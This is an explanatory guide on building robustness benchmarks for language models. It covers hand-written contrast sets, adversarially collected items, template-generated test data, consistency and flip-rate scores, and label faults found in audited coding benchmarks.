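# How to build robustness benchmarks for language models: curated, synthetic and rewritten test data

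## What a robustness benchmark measures and three ways to build one

A robustness benchmark is a set of test cases that check whether a language model keeps giving the right answer when its input changes in ways that should not affect the answer. Many of these benchmarks also include small edits that should change the answer. An ordinary benchmark asks each question once, in one wording. But users misspell words, phrase the same request in many ways and paste in recently revised documents, so a score on one wording doesn't show how well the model will handle these variations.

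Each test case, or *item*, consists of an input, any accompanying document, and a *label*, which is the expected answer or behaviour. Suppose a shop's returns policy reads "Orders placed before 1 March may be returned within 30 days, except sale items". A customer asks whether she can return, after ten days, a sale item she ordered in February. The order date and the number of days both meet the policy's conditions, but the label is "no", solely because the last three words exclude sale items.

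### Robustness as a relation

Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, argue that the everyday use of "robust" for a single thing, such as a coffee machine, is too loose to test. They define robustness as a relation between a target, which should stay stable, and a modifier, which changes. A complete robustness claim also states a domain (which changes to the modifier count) and a tolerance (how much the target may change). They would tolerate less change in a model that supports clinical decisions than in one that detects emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

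For a language model, the modifier is usually the input, and the target is how well the model does some task. Robustness is then the degree to which the model's correctness or behaviour holds when its input varies in a specified way. A claim that a model is robust can be checked only if it specifies the task, how the input varies and how much performance may change, as in "This model's accuracy on questions about returns policies falls by less than two points when the customer's message contains up to three typos."

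The looser usage also appears in law. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of robustness, but *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) points out that the article gives no parameters, metrics or thresholds. The paper also cites a technical standard that describes robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances, which no finite set of tests could establish. It proposes making developers specify "robustness of what" and "robustness to what" before they choose a test.

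*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) states the same idea mathematically. If *x* is the original input, *x′* the changed one and *d* a measure of distance between them, the admissible changes are those with *d*(*x*, *x′*) ≤ *ε*, where *ε* is a limit that the tester sets. Which changes qualify depends on the choice of *d*. If *d* counts changed words, replacing "except" with "including" in the returns policy is a distance of only one, even though it reverses the answer, while a complete rewording that keeps the answer the same is a large distance. A distance based on meaning works better, but it requires a second model to score how close two sentences are, and different models give different scores, especially in narrow specialised fields. Testers therefore still need to check that the label holds, even when the distance is small.

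### Natural and adversarial variation

Natural variation is variation in the input that occurs without anyone trying to break the model. Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*, list unusual capitalization, stray spaces and line breaks, missing punctuation, typos and paraphrases. Revised documents also count. For example, a shop may reword its returns page every season without changing the rules.

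Adversarial variation consists of changes that a tester chooses because they make the model fail. The tester usually finds them by search, trying changes on the model and keeping those that work. *ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for models that write code, leaves out such attacks on the grounds that they are hard to keep natural and often need more computation. It instead applies more than 30 kinds of change at random.

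The distinction depends on how the change was chosen, which is often impossible to tell from the text. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) describes a generator that produces paraphrases which keep a question's meaning and expose wrong answers. Any of them might have come from an ordinary user. The generator was trained against one small model on one set of factual questions, but its paraphrases also exposed failures in larger models and on other question sets.

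A failure rate on natural variation estimates how often users will encounter failures, provided the sample resembles what users send. A failure rate on adversarial variation shows that failures exist and gives some idea of how hard they are to find, but it doesn't estimate how often users will encounter them. This information matters most when someone has a motive to look for failures, such as a customer who wants a refund.

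In *FLUKE*, Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) made minimal edits to existing test items in six tasks and ran models up to GPT-5 on them. Overall, the models were less robust to fluent changes of syntax and style, and above all to negation, than to flipped letters. A builder who tests only typos will therefore probably overestimate the model's robustness.

### Changes that keep the label and changes that alter it

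A *seed item* is the original from which a builder makes one or more variants. In a benchmark, a change to a seed item is *meaning-preserving* if the old label is still correct. Rewording the question as "Can I send back something I bought in the February sale? It's been ten days" is meaning-preserving. Changing "30 days" to "60 days" in the policy is too, because the answer is still "no". This is looser than the everyday sense, because the second change alters the policy's meaning. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021), a survey, also distinguishes edits that change a text's meaning but keep its label from edits that change both.

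Other edits change the label. Deleting "except sale items" changes the answer to "yes". A *contrast set* is a seed item together with minimally edited versions, some of which have a different label. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad comparison of models, calls the two tests invariance (the edit keeps the meaning, so the prediction should stay the same) and equivariance (the edit changes the meaning). A benchmark with only invariance items would not detect a model that answers "no" to every question about returns. That model would pass every rewording of the example and fail only the version without the exception.

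Both tests need a clear label. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* restricted its invariance measure to classification, question answering and information retrieval, because for long free text it is difficult to specify how the reference answer should change.

Edits that builders believe preserve meaning often change it. The 2021 survey cites work in which a significant portion of supposedly label-preserving edits changed the label or left human raters in disagreement. Human annotators judged that over 90% of the changed prompts in *ReCode* kept their meaning, so several percent may not have. In one of the paper's examples, synonym substitution changes a request about words in a "string", the programming term for a piece of text, to one about words in a "chain", so a model may fail that item even if it read the prompt correctly.

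### Three ways to build the items

Builders get their items in three ways, and the returns question can come out of any of them.

- **Curated data** are items that people write, edit or select one by one. A writer composes the policy and the question by hand, then adds a partner in which "except" becomes "including" and the label becomes "yes".
- **Synthetic data** are items whose text a template, a program or a language model newly produces. A program might fill slots for the cut-off date, the number of days and the excluded goods, and work out the label from the values it chose. Alternatively, a language model invents a policy and a question to go with it.
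- **Rewritten data** are items that come from changing an existing real question, document or conversation. The builder takes the returns page of an actual shop and rewords it as "Sale items aside, anything ordered before 1 March can come back within 30 days", leaving the label at "no".

Synthetic and rewritten data differ in their starting point, though the same tool may produce both. *FLUKE* (Otmakhova and colleagues) used a language model to edit existing test items, so it belongs with rewritten data. People then checked the edited items, and mixing methods like this is common. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 43.3% used new items written by hand, 42.6% reused data from existing benchmarks and 31.2% used data generated by language models. Only 33.6% relied on a single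 source. The reuse figure includes items taken over unchanged, so it overstates how common rewriting is.

### Scores

Suppose a benchmark has *N* seed items, each with one changed version. Write *A* for the model's accuracy on the originals and *A′* for its accuracy on the changed versions. Now take ten items. The model gets eight right in the original form and eight right in the changed form, but they are not the same eight:

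| | Changed version right | Changed version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original right | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Original wrong | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 8 | 2 | 10 |

The usual scores come out as follows.

| Score | Formula | Ten-item case |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy drop | *A* − *A′* | 0 |
| Relative drop | (*A* − *A′*) / *A* | 0 |
| Consistency | groups with every item right / all groups | 6/10 = 60% |
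| Worst-case accuracy over *s* variants | seed items with all *s* variants right / *N* | 8/10 = 80% (*s* = 1) |
| Right-to-wrong flip rate | items that go from right to wrong / items right originally | 2/8 = 25% |
| Wrong-to-right flip rate | items that go from wrong to right / items wrong originally | 2/2 = 100% |

The accuracy drop is zero, but the model is right both times on only six of the ten items. *TIVS* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, shows that *N*(*A′* − *A*) equals the number of wrong-to-right flips minus the number of right-to-wrong flips. The change in accuracy therefore depends only on the difference between the two counts, and here two flips each way cancel. When accuracy is 80% on both versions, consistency can be anywhere from 60% to 80%, and the ten-item example is at the bottom of that range.

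**Relative drop** is the fall in accuracy divided by the model's original accuracy. A 20-point fall is a relative drop of 25% for a model that started at 80%, and 50% for one that started at 40%. According to *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (2026), 0 means no loss and 1 means complete failure under the changed input. The name can mislead because Wang and colleagues use worst-case accuracy in place of *A′*. If a model scores 80% on the originals, 72% on the average variant and 56% when all five variants must be correct, its relative drop is 10% using average accuracy and 30% using worst-case accuracy.

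**Worst-case accuracy** counts a seed item as solved only if the model gets all *s* of its variants right, so adding variants can never raise the score. If a model had an independent 95% chance of getting each variant right, it would solve 77% of seed items at *s* = 5 and 60% at *s* = 10. Real errors cluster on particular seed items, so the drop is generally smaller, but a worst-case figure means very little if *s* isn't reported. Consistency applies the same all-or-nothing count to a whole group, which includes the original and, in a contrast set, the versions with a different label.

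Papers calculate **flip rates** with different denominators. The table divides by the number of items that were originally right (or wrong), which gives the chance that a right answer becomes wrong (or a wrong one right). Wang and colleagues instead add up flips in both directions and divide by *N*, which here gives 4/10. Otmakhova and colleagues use the same method. Wang and colleagues count improvements because a model that solves an item only after a rewording still depends on the wording. *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* (2025) takes the same view. Wang and colleagues qualify the claim with "arguably", which seems fair because only right-to-wrong flips take a correct answer away from a user. Reporting the two rates separately avoids having to decide whether improvements should count.

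Cancelling flips are common in real results. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) paraphrased questions from four benchmarks and compared each model's response to the original with its majority response across the wordings. Average accuracy across the wordings typically moved by 0 to 5 points. On questions about common misconceptions, the small model Qwen3 1.7B had exactly the same accuracy by majority vote as it had on the originals, but its graded response (correct, incorrect or not attempted) differed on 23% of questions. Human annotators judged 92–98% of about 1,250 paraphrase pairs to be equivalent, so faulty paraphrases could explain some of the 23% but are unlikely to explain most of it. *ReverseMath* (2026), which pairs mathematics problems with reversed counterparts, sorts results into the same four cells as the ten-item table and reports substantial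 flips in both directions for several models.

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, tested newer models with a cruder change, putting about 10,000 tokens (word fragments) of meaningless pseudo-words before each question. GPT-4.1 scored 78.0% on a multiple-choice exam without the pseudo-words, and its average stayed the same when they were added. However, its accuracy on individual questions changed by an average of 4.3 points, up or down, and fell by 19.7 points on the worst-affected tenth. GPT-5.5 was steadier. Its average changed by at most 0.9 points on any of four benchmarks, but its accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of questions still fell by between 4.3 and 12.2 points.

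Those per-question figures had to account for chance. A model that picks its words partly at random will flip on some questions even when the prompt stays the same, and choosing the worst tenth after seeing the results tends to select questions where chance made the change look larger. Zhang and colleagues therefore sampled 20 responses per question with the added text and 20 without, estimated how much movement chance alone would produce, and subtracted it. Faghih and colleagues turned random sampling off. Without either step, a flip rate from a single run mixes the effect of the change with noise.

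Some answers are more likely to flip than others. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), a benchmark of altered French inputs, grouped the originally correct answers of six models by the gap in probability between the model's top two choices. In all six, right-to-wrong flips were most frequent where the gap was smallest. Zhang and colleagues found a similar but weaker pattern, in which a model's uncertainty about a question was modestly related to the size of the change and hardly at all to its direction. The questions affected also differed from model to model, with an average correlation of 0.00 on the multiple-choice exam. A fixed list of fragile questions collected on one model is therefore unlikely to be useful for the next, at least where the alteration is irrelevant text.

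None of these scores is enough on its own. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tests models that judge whether a robot has carried out an instruction. It treats accuracy and stability under rewording as separate properties, since a model can be consistent across paraphrases and still systematically wrong. A weak model may also look stable because it has few correct answers to lose. GPT-4.1's score hardly changed on the hardest of Zhang and colleagues' four benchmarks, where it had only 3.8% right to begin with.

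### Grounds for comparing the methods

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a score reflects the property it is said to measure. If a benchmark consists of questions about returns with typos added, a high score is decent evidence that a model can handle typos in those questions, but weak evidence that it is robust in general. Wrong labels, changes that no user would make, and an answer format that is harder for the model than the question all lower validity. Bean and colleagues found that 53.4% of the benchmarks they reviewed came with at least some evidence of construct validity.

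*Contamination* is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. Suppose the returns question and its "no" were on a web page that went into training. The model may then answer from memory and fail on the reworded version, and the accuracy drop will look like sensitivity to wording when it is really the loss of a remembered answer. If the reworded version was on the page as well, the drop disappears and the model looks robust. Either way the score has lost its meaning, so contamination is in the end a threat to validity. It gets separate treatment because the three methods differ so much in their exposure to it: a rewritten item starts from text that may already be public, while a program can produce new items for each test. (Whether an update really defeats memorisation is a further matter, for which researchers use two measures, fidelity and contamination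 resistance.)

A benchmark's size affects both its precision and its cost. In a set of ten items, one answer moves the score by ten percentage points, and small sets have a large sampling error, the chance variation that comes from testing these items and not others. However, Bean and colleagues note that a smaller, well-sampled set can have higher construct validity than a larger one and require less computation. Adding five variants to each of 1,000 seed items means collecting 6,000 responses from every model and checking the variants' 5,000 labels. A method that produces items cheaply may therefore cost more overall than the alternatives if most of the money goes on checking labels.

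## Writing and editing test items by hand

Writing a benchmark by hand involves deciding what the items should test, training people to write them, and verifying that the labels are right. *CONDAQA* (Ravichander, Gardner and Marasović, 2022) documents this process in unusual detail. The benchmark tests whether models understand negation in Wikipedia passages, and 36 crowdworkers took about seven months to produce its 14,182 questions.

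### From specification to accepted item

A specification states which property the items test and what a writer may change. CondaQA's writers had to write questions about what a negated statement implies, because questions about the stated fact tend to contain clues that let a model answer correctly while ignoring the negation. For the returns policy, a specification might limit edits to the exception, keep the customer's message fixed, and allow the answers "yes", "no" and "the policy doesn't say".

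Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, recommend listing the phenomena to test first, then tagging each edit with the one it targets. They did this for DROP, a set of questions that require counting, sorting and arithmetic over a passage. The model they tested scored 67.5 on edits that added a reasoning step but only 47.3 on edits that reordered events, a difference that a single average would have hidden.

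Who should write the items depends on the subject. Ravichander and colleagues gave applicants a 12-question exam on the instructions, admitted those who scored above 70%, and then gave them over 15 rounds of feedback. Gardner and colleagues prefer that a dataset's own authors edit it, because the phenomena it is meant to test can be hard to explain to non-experts. Advanced mathematics needs specialists. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) used 12 PhD students for *MATH-Perturb*, while Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) recruited contributors to *Soohak* largely by writing to mathematics departments and individual researchers. Most *Soohak* contributors had to sign a statement that they had written their problems without AI. Several submitted model-generated problems anyway, and the team banned them.

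Giving writers some choice of material helps during drafting. CondaQA's writers picked one passage out of ten, because some passages are hard to edit, such as a text about Gödel's incompleteness theorems, where it is hard to reverse the negation. After each edit, they also had to make the rest of the passage consistent with the change. In the returns policy, a writer who changes "except sale items" to "including sale items" must also delete any later sentence that says sale purchases are final.

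A second person then reviews each draft. For MATH-Perturb, an independent annotator checked every answer, and the team rechecked every problem where the answer from o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, differed from the label. Son and colleagues similarly compared labels with several models' solutions, and corrected 87 submissions through their review. Comparing labels with model answers takes little effort, but it can't catch a wrong label when the model gives the same wrong answer.

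The strongest check is to have people who did not write the item answer it. Five people answered each question in CondaQA's development and test sets, and a question stayed in only if at least four agreed. Ravichander and colleagues discarded 1,430 questions from the two sets, about 15% of the candidates. The rule also removes most questions whose correct answer is "don't know", so they had to check those by hand and put the sound ones back. The same thing could easily happen with the returns policy. If a writer changes the exception to "except personalised items", the right answer is "don't know", because the customer never said whether her purchase was personalised. Some people would answer "yes" and others "don't know", and the agreement rule would remove a sound item.

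Independent answers also provide a human score for comparison, which in CondaQA was 91% accuracy and 81% consistency. They are harder to obtain for more difficult problems. Son and colleagues found it impractical to get independent solutions to most of their research-level problems, so an outside organisation examined a random sample and flagged about 5% of it for possible faults. Son and colleagues also had five teams of five people attempt 79 problems in about four and a half hours. The team of PhD researchers scored below the best undergraduates, which Son and colleagues attributed partly to the time limit, so a human baseline collected this way measures speed as well as knowledge.

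### Contrast sets

Gardner and colleagues proposed contrast sets to address gaps in ordinary test data. If nearly every item of a certain kind has the same answer, a model can learn that pattern and score well without doing the task. Filling every gap is impossible, so contrast sets consist of slightly edited versions of individual test items, and most of the edits change the label.

CondaQA uses three kinds of edit. A paraphrase edit expresses the negation differently, a scope edit changes what the negation applies to, and an affirmative edit removes it. Applied to the returns policy, with the customer still asking whether she can return, after ten days, a sale item she ordered in February, they give:

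| Version | Policy | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Orders placed before 1 March may be returned within 30 days, except sale items | no |
| Paraphrase edit | … within 30 days, provided they are not sale items | no |
| Scope edit | … within 30 days, except sale items ordered in January | yes |
| Affirmative edit | … within 30 days, including sale items | yes |

A model that answers "no" whenever the policy excludes anything gets three of the four right and fails only the scope edit. Its accuracy is 75%, but its consistency, the more informative figure, is zero.

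An edit doesn't always change a test item's label. In CondaQA, affirmative edits changed the answer for 77.7% of questions and scope edits changed it for 70.6%, so each version needed its own answer.

Gardner and colleagues wrote up to about 1,000 edited items for each of ten existing datasets. Most datasets took one to three minutes per item, although sentences for grammatical analysis took 15. Every model they tested did worse on the edited items. On DROP, the score fell from 79.9 to 54.2, with a consistency of 39%. Accuracy at judging whether a film reviewer liked the film fell from 93.8% to 84.2%, with a consistency of 77.8%.

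To check whether the edited items were simply harder, researchers who had not written them answered items from four of the datasets before and after editing. Their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points, while the models' scores on the same datasets fell by 4.6 to 15.2 points. Some of the edits evidently made items a little harder for people too, but not by enough to explain the drop in the models' scores.

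Those models are long out of date. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, a paper mainly about machine-generated versions of CondaQA and DROP, ran two newer ones on the human-written originals:

| CondaQA development set | People | o3-mini | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on original passages | 91.9% | 72.4% | 78.8% |
| Consistency, paraphrase edits | 93.6% | 69.6% | 76.5% |
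| Consistency, scope edits | 86.5% | 55.5% | 62.8% |
| Consistency, affirmative edits | 88.2% | 56.9% | 67.3% |
| Consistency, whole group | 81.6% | 45.9% | 48.5% |

Both models performed better when a negation was reworded than when what it covered was changed. They date from early 2025 or before, so their exact scores are weak evidence of how current systems perform.

A contrast set gives stronger evidence when a model fails than when it passes. Gardner and colleagues point out that annotators can write only a few of the possible edits to an item, so a model that passes them all may still fail on others.

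### Writing against a live model

Another approach is to have people write items while a model answers them, and keep the items it gets wrong. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) did this for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a passage makes a statement definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. A writer received a passage and a target label, wrote a statement to fit, and immediately saw the probability the model gave each label. If the model was right, the writer tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later ones. Two other people then checked each statement the model had mislabeled, and a third settled disagreements. After each round, the team trained a stronger model with the new data and repeated the process on new passages. Dynabench, a web platform launched in 2020, offered the same kind of collection for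 a range of tasks.

The checking step is very important. Over three rounds, the model disagreed with the writer's label on 18.5% of statements, but the checkers confirmed a model error on only 9.5%. About half of the apparent failures may therefore have come from the writer's mistakes or ambiguous statements. This is not surprising, because someone trying to fool a model will drift towards statements whose correct label is debatable.

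The method also ties a benchmark to the model that the writers were trying to fool. BERT, the model used in the first round, scores exactly 0% on that round's test set, because the set contains only items that it got wrong. RoBERTa, a stronger model with the same training data, scores 47.6%. Writers composed the next two rounds against versions of RoBERTa, and there the order reverses:

| Test set (both models trained on the same two ordinary datasets) | BERT | RoBERTa |
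|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inference items (SNLI) | 91.3% | 92.6% |
| Round 1, written against BERT | 0.0% | 47.6% |
| Round 2, written against RoBERTa | 28.9% | 25.4% |
| Round 3, written against RoBERTa | 28.8% | 22.1% |

Guessing would score 33%, so both models do worse than chance on rounds 2 and 3. Nie and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that writers had found weaknesses common to this class of model. But ranking the two models by their scores on those rounds would put the weaker one first.

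Gardner and colleagues kept models out of their editing process because they thought watching a model's answers while writing would bias the items towards that model's quirks. They do accept trying a model on a handful of early edits to see which phenomena are worth the effort. Gill and colleagues, citing Bowman and Dahl (2021), also question whether adversarially collected items still resemble natural language. For a robustness benchmark, a sensible compromise is to use a model to discover kinds of failure and then write the items without it.

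### Behaviour checklists

In CheckList (Ribeiro et al., 2020), the builder starts with the capabilities a model should have, such as vocabulary and negation, and lists them as the rows of a grid. The columns are three types of test. A minimum functionality test is a simple item that any competent model should get right. An invariance test changes the input but keeps its meaning, so the answer should stay the same. A directional expectation test changes the input in a way that should shift the answer in a known direction.

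The negation row for a shop's assistant might contain three items. The first pairs a one-line policy, "Sale items cannot be returned", with a question about a sale item. The second is the same question with the customer's name changed. The third adds another exclusion, which should never make the model more confident that a return is allowed. Even easy items like these can reveal failures. Ravichander and colleagues quote the CheckList finding that a version of BERT trained to answer questions about passages couldn't handle simple examples of negation.

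An empty cell in the grid shows that nobody has written that test, but the grid can't show a capability that is missing from its rows. Gardner and colleagues say they don't expect even experts' intuition to uncover every gap in a dataset, and the same limit applies to a list of capabilities.

### Edited and newly written mathematics problems

Two recent mathematics benchmarks apply these ideas to much stronger models. Huang and colleagues made two kinds of edit to 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a widely used set of competition questions. A *simple* edit leaves the original method of solution intact, while a *hard* edit changes about as little text but makes that method fail. Both change the final answer, so a model can't succeed by repeating a memorised one.

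In one problem, ten people sit at a round table and three of them, chosen at random, give presentations. The task is to find the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people and 10 consecutive trios, so the answer is 1/12. The hard edit has the three present in a specific order and requires the first and second presenters to be neighbours, and the second and third to be neighbours too. The three must still sit in consecutive seats, but the person in the middle must also present second, which happens in a third of the possible orders, so the answer becomes 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this right in half of 20 attempts. In some of the others, it treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12.

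| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |

Huang and colleagues report headline drops of 16.5 points for o1-mini and 12.9 for Gemini from simple edits to hard ones. Compared with the original problems, the drops on hard edits are 15.8 and 14.3 points. All 18 models in the study date from early 2025 or before, so current models would probably do better.

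It is debatable how much of the drop is a failure of robustness, because the hard versions are also harder mathematics, and a model that read every word correctly could still lose points. Huang and colleagues designed them to need deeper understanding, and *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025), a later paper on altered mathematics problems, likewise notes that the edits make the problems more complex. To separate the two causes, Huang and colleagues inspected 20 errors by hand for each of two models, and attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorisation, such as applying a familiar technique without checking that it still fitted. The samples are small, but they suggest that most of the errors had some other cause. Human scores on both versions, like those Gardner and colleagues collected, would have helped to distinguish a lack of robustness from the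 added difficulty.

The simple edits are easier to interpret because the solution method stays the same. Most models scored only slightly lower on them. The exception was MetaMath-13B, a small model specialised in mathematics. It solved 32.3% of the original problems from MATH's training half, but only 7.3% after a simple edit. On problems from the test half, its accuracy rose from 5.2% to 7.8%. Its score on the training half most likely came largely from memory.

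*Soohak* takes the other route, with 439 problems that more than 60 mathematicians contributed. Of these, 340 form the Challenge part, at graduate and research level. The other 99 have no valid answer as written. Nobody set out to write them as traps. They are submissions that reviewers rejected for contradictions, missing assumptions or the lack of a unique answer, and a model gets credit only if it recognises that the problem is faulty. Son and colleagues report the average over three attempts:

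| Model | Challenge | Flawed problems |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 30.4% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5 | 26.4% | 43.1% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 13.9% | 30.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10.4% | 26.6% |
| GLM-5 | 9.6% | 49.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.0% | 2.7% |

Skill at solving problems evidently doesn't guarantee skill at spotting flawed ones. GLM-5 came first on the flawed problems and close to last on the Challenge part. More computation didn't reliably help either. When GPT-OSS-120B switched from medium to high reasoning effort, the share of Challenge problems it solved at least once in three attempts rose from 18.5% to 26.5%, but the share on the flawed problems fell from 60.6% to 52.5%. Newer models may score differently on both sets.

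The Challenge scores have the same weakness as scores on a set written against a live model. For about two thirds of the problems, the team accepted a submission only if several large open models failed it, including GPT-OSS-120B and a version of Qwen3-235B. Those two models therefore score low partly because of how the problems were selected. Son and colleagues suggest that open models generalize less reliably to unpublished mathematics, but their data is weak evidence for this because they filtered the problems only against open models.

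To test robustness, the flawed part also needs a repaired version of each faulty problem for comparison. Including both versions would make it a contrast set and would show whether a model detects the flaw or flags problems of that kind even when they are sound.

### Author habits

People who write many items repeat themselves, and models can learn the repetitions. In SNLI, an older inference dataset, statements containing "sleeping", "tv" or "cat" almost never follow from the passage, so a model can rule out one label without reading the passage. In DROP, "2" is the most common answer to questions that begin "How many", and questions about which event came first tend to follow the order of the passage. If the writers of a returns benchmark always signal "yes" with "including" and "no" with "except", a model can answer correctly by checking which of those words appears.

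*Adversarial NLI* offers a way to measure how much a model benefits from training on other work by the test set's writers. Nie and colleagues reserved some writers for the test set, so that no model could train on their work. RoBERTa, trained on all three rounds of data, scored 53.7% on the full test set but 49.7% on the reserved writers' items. Those items weren't harder in themselves, since a RoBERTa model trained on none of the benchmark's data scored 31.4% on them and 31.1% overall. Most of the four-point gap is therefore probably due to the trained model's familiarity with the other writers.

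The risk grows when a few people write a large share of the items. Five students submitted 434 problems to Son and colleagues, and most went into Soohak-Mini, an easier companion set of 702 problems. Contributors to that set said they often reworked existing contest problems, keeping the central trick and changing the numbers or the setting. A cap on items per author is a simple precaution.

A builder can also test for habits by hiding part of each item. If a model still beats chance when it sees only the question, the question contains clues to the answer. *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025) reports that no model can solve CondaQA from the question, the type of edit or the negating word alone. Ravichander and colleagues also trained BERT to predict a passage's type of edit from its text, and BERT did only slightly better than chance. Most of that advantage came from affirmative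 edits, where the missing negation is a clue.

### Faulty items that experts approved

Test items can be flawed even after people carefully review each one. The best-documented examples come from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, which are coding benchmarks rather than robustness benchmarks. Each task gives a model a real software project and a description of a problem to fix. Hidden tests then check whether the fix is correct, so they serve the same purpose as a label.

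For SWE-bench Verified, three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks, and 500 were kept. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 of these, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. It found material faults in 59.4% of the audited tasks. That rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and impossible tasks are much more likely than sound ones to be in that group. The audit found about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the full 500, but the true share could be higher because nobody audited the other 362.

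The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required details the description never mentioned. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a working solution failed if it gave the function another name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features that weren't in the description. One task described a single bug, but its tests covered three. A returns benchmark would have the same fault if its grader accepted "No, sale items are excluded" but rejected a plain "No".

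OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, partly because models had also memorised some of the fixes, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It later withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had flagged 286 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks as suspect. AI agents supervised by a researcher examined the flagged tasks and judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of all public tasks). Engineers, working five to a task, put the number at 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

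Faults can also raise scores. Models had reached a pass rate of 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, so if 30% of the tasks are broken, models must be passing at least a third of the broken ones. Tests that check too little would explain some of these passes, because they accept incomplete fixes. The engineers named such tests as the most common fault. An audit that looks only at items models fail, like the one of SWE-bench Verified, will mostly miss faults that raise scores.

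Label errors distort scores more in a contrast set than in an ordinary benchmark, because one wrong label can make the score for a whole group wrong. If 5% of labels were wrong, which is Son and colleagues' upper estimate for their own collection, and the errors fell at random, about 19% of groups of four (1 − 0.95⁴) would contain at least one wrong label. A model that answered every item correctly would then have a consistency of only about 81%.

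## Generating test items from templates and programs

A program can generate a test item and compute its label at the same time, so nobody has to judge the answer afterwards. This removes a slow step in writing items by hand and a common source of wrong labels. The builder instead works on the template, a text with gaps that the program fills in. A mistake in the template appears in every item generated from it.

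### Turning the returns question into a template

For the returns policy, a builder would go through five steps:

1. Choose the variables and the values each may take. Here they are the order date (1 February to 31 March, which is 59 dates in an ordinary year), the item type (sale or full price) and the number of days since the order (1 to 60).
2. State the constraints that rule out impossible combinations. If the message also mentions today's date, it must equal the order date plus the days elapsed.
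3. Write the rule that computes the label. The answer is "yes" if the order date is before 1 March, the item is full price and no more than 30 days have passed. Otherwise it is "no".
4. Write the text with gaps: "I ordered a [sale / full-price] jacket on [date], [number] days ago. Can I return it?"
5. Draw values at random, fill the gaps, and store the text with its label.

This template yields 59 × 2 × 60 = 7,080 distinct items. Only 28 × 1 × 30 = 840 of them have the label "yes", so a model that always answers "no" would score 88% on a random sample. It is better to choose the label first and then draw values that fit it. Random sampling also produces few borderline cases. About 7% of the items have an order date next to the cut-off (28 February or 1 March) or a number of days next to the limit (30 or 31), and these are the ones that would expose a model that misreads "before" or "within".

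Adding gaps for 20 products and 50 customer names would bring the template's output to 7.08 million items, but they would still cover only eight situations, because each of the three conditions is either met or not. A gap in the policy itself is more useful. If the program can put either "except" or "including" before "sale items", it produces contrast sets with exact labels. Switching the word changes the answer only for the 840 test items in which a sale product meets the other two conditions.

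A label that follows from the rule can still be disputable if the rule is ambiguous. The policy doesn't specify whether the 30 days begin with the order or the delivery. If parcels take up to five days to arrive, the labels are in doubt for the 140 items about full-price jackets ordered in February, 31 to 35 days ago. In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) found a similar ambiguity in an arithmetic template. The question was how much more likely one result with dice was than another, which could mean a ratio or a difference in percentage points, so they added words to specify percentage points.

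### GSM-Symbolic

In the best-known example, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school arithmetic problems, into templates and generated 50 instances of each, which made 50 parallel test sets of 100 questions. If a model scored higher on the original questions than on the new ones, it might have seen the originals in training.

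*LPDS* (Mondorf, Bell and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one of the templates, in which a cook peels *N*₁ shrimps a minute and sautés *N*₂ at a time, with each batch taking *T* minutes. The answer is the total time she needs for *S* shrimps, *S*/*N*₁ + (*S*/*N*₂) × *T*. Both divisions must give whole numbers, and only 131 of the 1,260 combinations of *S*, *N*₁ and *N*₂ within the template's ranges meet that condition. Because of constraints like this, Mirzadeh and colleagues slightly widened the number ranges to get enough instances, a decision that later drew criticism.

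A program confirmed that the original values satisfied each template's conditions and led to the original answer. People checked ten random instances of each template. After the evaluation, the team also reviewed any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly.

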